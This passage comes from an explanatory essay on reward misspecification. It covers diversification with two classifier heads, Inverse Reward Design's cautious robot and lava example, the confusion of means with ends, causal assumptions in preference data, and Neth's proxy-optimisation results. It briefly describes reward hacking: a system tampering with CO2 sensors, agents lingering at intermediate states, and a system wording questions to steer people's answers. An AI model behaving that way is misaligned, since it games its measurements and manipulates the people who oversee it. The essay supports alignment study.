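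Their method trains a network with two output heads, both of which learn to label the training images correctly. The network also receives unlabelled images from the new setting, where some cows stand on sand. On these images, training penalises the heads in proportion to the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.

Suppose the unlabelled images contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often. The mutual information between an animal classifier and a background classifier is 0. It is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) between two identical animal classifiers, and also between an animal classifier and one that always gives the opposite answer, so the second head cannot avoid the penalty by reversing the first.

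A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most. One labelled image of a cow in the desert can be enough to choose between the heads. In tests where the misleading feature was perfectly correlated with the label in training, the method did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

The unlabelled images have to be suitable, though. If every one of them reverses the training correlation, the background classifier always contradicts the animal classifier. Their mutual information is then high (0.69), so the method penalises the pair it should find. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a rival method that rewards disagreement works best in this case but worse on balanced images. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when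 the images departed from its ideal mix. Using the second-best choice of network and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement.

Armstrong makes a related point about images that show the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also identifies it, so hundreds of classifiers fit the data. Which classifiers are worth considering depends on which features vary independently in the unlabelled images. The method therefore suits new situations that developers can already sample, but not unforeseen ones.

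### Three replies to Armstrong

A network trained on large amounts of text may already distinguish a stopped heart from brain death, so a case with one but not the other need not confuse it. Armstrong expects richer concepts to help. Suppose a system learns its objective from videos of happy people. The objective "make videos like these" fits the data perfectly. For a system with a good model of the world, "make people happy" is also a fairly simple explanation, and far simpler than one involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong strongly believes this but says it remains unproven.

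Richer concepts are most useful where people already agree on how to extend a label to new cases and the training data reflect that agreement. Otherwise, they give the model possible ways to extend the label but don't determine which one it learns. The result may then depend arbitrarily on pretraining, as it did for the reward models that preferred "Love" or "Freedom" depending on their base model.

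Developers can also have the system ask people about new cases. This works if the system detects that its candidates disagree, people have an answer, and there is time to ask. The cow in the desert meets all three conditions. But people may have no settled view of an unfamiliar case, or may change their minds later. Armstrong regards votes for women as a successful extension of the principle that "all men are created equal", although its authors did not intend that. A capable system might predict how people would respond to each wording of a question, and could then choose the wording that leads to a particular answer.

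Some rewards need no ambiguous labels because a computer can check them. Franklin and colleagues say that concepts with a mathematical definition are an exception and do not splinter. Checkmate means the same in every chess position, and a program can verify a formal proof without judging whether it is convincing. Such rewards work well where the formal condition is exactly what the developers want. They are less reliable for software, because tests cover only some inputs, and they fail if the system can interfere with the measurement. A system rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings, for example, might tamper with the sensors. Even an exact reward does not determine what a policy learns to pursue, since the agent in CoinRun ran past the coin although its reward was correct.

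### A written reward as evidence

Designers can treat a written reward as evidence of what they want instead of a complete definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this, assuming that designers write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass, but forgets about lava because there is none where the robot trains.

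Let w be the true weights on the terrain features, and let φ be the average amounts of each feature on the routes that the written reward produces in training. The probability that w is correct, given the written reward, is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(βw·φ)/Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone writes a reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. No training route crosses lava, so the amount of lava in φ is zero whatever the designer writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot is as uncertain about that weight after seeing the written reward as it was before.

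Suppose a robot's reward weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses one square of lava and is otherwise worth 5, while a detour is worth 3. The direct route has the higher expected reward, 5 against 3, so uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, a form of the pessimism that developers also apply to reward models. The direct route is worth −5 in the worst case, so the robot takes the detour.

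The same inference also works when features that matched in training later differ. In another test, two sensors always gave the same reading in training, and the written reward relied on one of them. Later, that sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could go to these squares. A reward based on either sensor fitted the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

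The cautious robot can avoid lava even when lava has no feature of its own. In a harder version of the experiment, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square, and a linear reward fitted to examples of grass, dirt and the target gave lava arbitrary scores. The cautious robot still avoided lava in most cases. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target, which hid the fact that lava was unfamiliar.

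Worst-case planning also needs a baseline, because adding a constant to the features can change which route has the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparing with baseline features as one option, along with taking the worst case for each state or for each whole route. In initial tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average features from training worked best as the baseline, and taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it over the whole route.

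The same caution that keeps the robot away from lava would also keep it away from an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about such cases. The method also requires a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern. If designers make the same systematic mistake even in familiar situations, the robot may assign high probability to a wrong reward.

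### Confusing means with ends

People value some outcomes for their own sake and others because they lead to something better. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that slightly confusing the two in a reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. The table adds illustrative numbers to their three-state example.

| State | True reward per step | Possible moves |
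|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to reach the means with a 1% chance of success |
| Means | −1 | Stay, or go to the goal |
| Goal | 100 | Return to the common state |

An agent that always tries to move on takes an average of 102 steps per round, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 99 per round, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, earning −1 per step.

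Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means 5 points. The goal still has by far the highest score, but the agent can visit it only rarely, so continuing to the goal earns about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the means forever.

Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by writing the learned reward as

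(1 − c) × true reward + c × value,

where a state's value is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there on, relative to its long-run average. In the example, staying at the means becomes the best policy under the learned reward once c exceeds about 0.02. Just below that point, the agent still behaves perfectly.

Ordinary comparisons can cause this confusion because people often prefer behaviour that ends in a promising position. If they judge single steps by the immediate reward plus the value of the state reached, but the model is fitted as if they judged by reward alone, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete confusion (c = 1). When they compare longer stretches of behaviour, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

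An agent that collects a bonus at every step it spends in a promising state can gain by staying there. Potential shaping also rewards progress, but the reward depends on the change in potential, so without discounting the agent gains nothing by staying.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. A therapist may start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and then gradually lengthen the time. A reward learned from therapists' transcripts might give points for each short success. The points would stop once the patient was cured, so the system might repeat the first exercise indefinitely.

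Hand-written rewards can have the same fault. In one early experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination learned to circle the destination instead of arriving. The proofs of severe loss cover only the three-state example, and real learned rewards are unlikely to mix reward and value so exactly. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble mainly where the agent can rarely visit the most rewarding states but can easily return to promising states with little reward of their own.

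### What preference data must contain

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats learning from comparisons as a problem of causal inference. A prompt and its two answers correspond to a medical treatment, and the person's choice corresponds to the outcome. To predict choices between new answers, developers need to know what a person would have chosen if shown something else. The table lists assumptions that together make this possible.

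| Assumption | Meaning | How data collection can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one the person would make for that prompt and those answers | Recording errors |
| Unconfoundedness | What people see is unrelated to what they tend to prefer | Users write the prompts and then judge the answers |
| Latent sufficiency | A limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward | The model's features omit something that people care about |
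| Latent positivity | Every combination of these features has some chance of appearing | Some features always occur together |

The last two conditions replace the requirement that every possible prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing, which no dataset of text could meet. If all four conditions hold, developers can predict the choice between two new answers from the average choice between old answers with the same features.

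Opportunistic data collection often violates unconfoundedness. Medical experts, for instance, ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and are more likely to appreciate those answers. A reward model trained on their choices may overrate jargon for a layperson who asks the same question. Assigning prompts to people at random would correct this error, whereas collecting more data of the same kind would not.

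Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme case with two groups of annotators. One group judged the helpfulness of answers to ordinary requests, and the other judged the harmlessness of answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful ones. All three reward models they trained were told which standard to apply, but their accuracy fell to just below 55% when the standards and prompts were swapped. Accuracy rose when the training data contained more mixed cases or when the models learned shared text features before applying either standard. It rose further when training also discouraged those features from revealing which group had judged the text.

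Another experiment used answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. The true reward was one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and the reward models had to learn it from the texts without seeing the scores. In the test data, the correlation between the two scores was either the same as in the training data or negative.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
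|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The gap grows from 4.8 to 9.8 percentage points. It exists even without a training correlation, so the correlation can't explain all of it. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so ordinary preference data can be well into the harmful range.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend varying features deliberately instead of collecting whatever comparisons users happen to produce. Tie training, for example, varies spurious features while holding true value fixed. They also suggest asking people to explain their choices, which could reveal the standard they applied. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several environments may allow weaker ones.

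### When an incomplete objective does harm

Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes several kinds of proxy. A subset proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. A simplified proxy includes them all but combines them too crudely, for example with equal weights. A correlated proxy uses different features that usually accompany the important ones.

Neth's main results concern subset proxies and build on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In that model, every feature uses some of a limited resource. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on that feature could increase the proxy instead.

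Suppose x is happiness, y is beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If both matter equally, the best outcome is x and y at about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss from a starting point of (3, 3), where the total is 6, but a gain from (2, 2), where it is 4. The same incomplete objective can therefore do harm or good depending on the starting point.

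Neth gives two conditions under which maximising a proxy goes wrong. It cannot reach the best outcome if every best outcome keeps at least one feature the proxy omits above its minimum. It leads to something worse than the present if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Neth finds this second, stronger condition plausible when the omitted features contribute a lot to value.

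The kind of proxy also affects the loss. The next table uses the same resource limit but makes happiness three times as important, so the true value is 3x + y.

| Quantity maximised | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + y (true value) | 3.91 | 2.32 | 14.0 |
| x + y (simplified proxy) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 13.3 |
| x (subset proxy) | 4.25 | 0 | 12.7 |
| y (subset proxy) | 0 | 4.25 | 4.2 |

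Here, using the wrong weights does less harm than leaving out either feature, and leaving out the more important one is disastrous. A correlated proxy can fail in the same way. If only happiness matters but the system maximises beauty because the two usually go together, the outcome contains no happiness.

The theorem applies only when features compete for resources. If the measured feature can improve without taking resources from the others, the omitted features need not get worse. The theorem also describes only the end of optimisation, so a proxy may be useful for a long time before it does harm. Developers could switch to a new proxy whenever the old one starts to fail, but choosing the best replacement would require measuring the features they left out because they were hard to measure. Stopping when true value starts to fall requires less information, because developers need to know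 only whether it is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell if the damage is delayed or has other possible causes.
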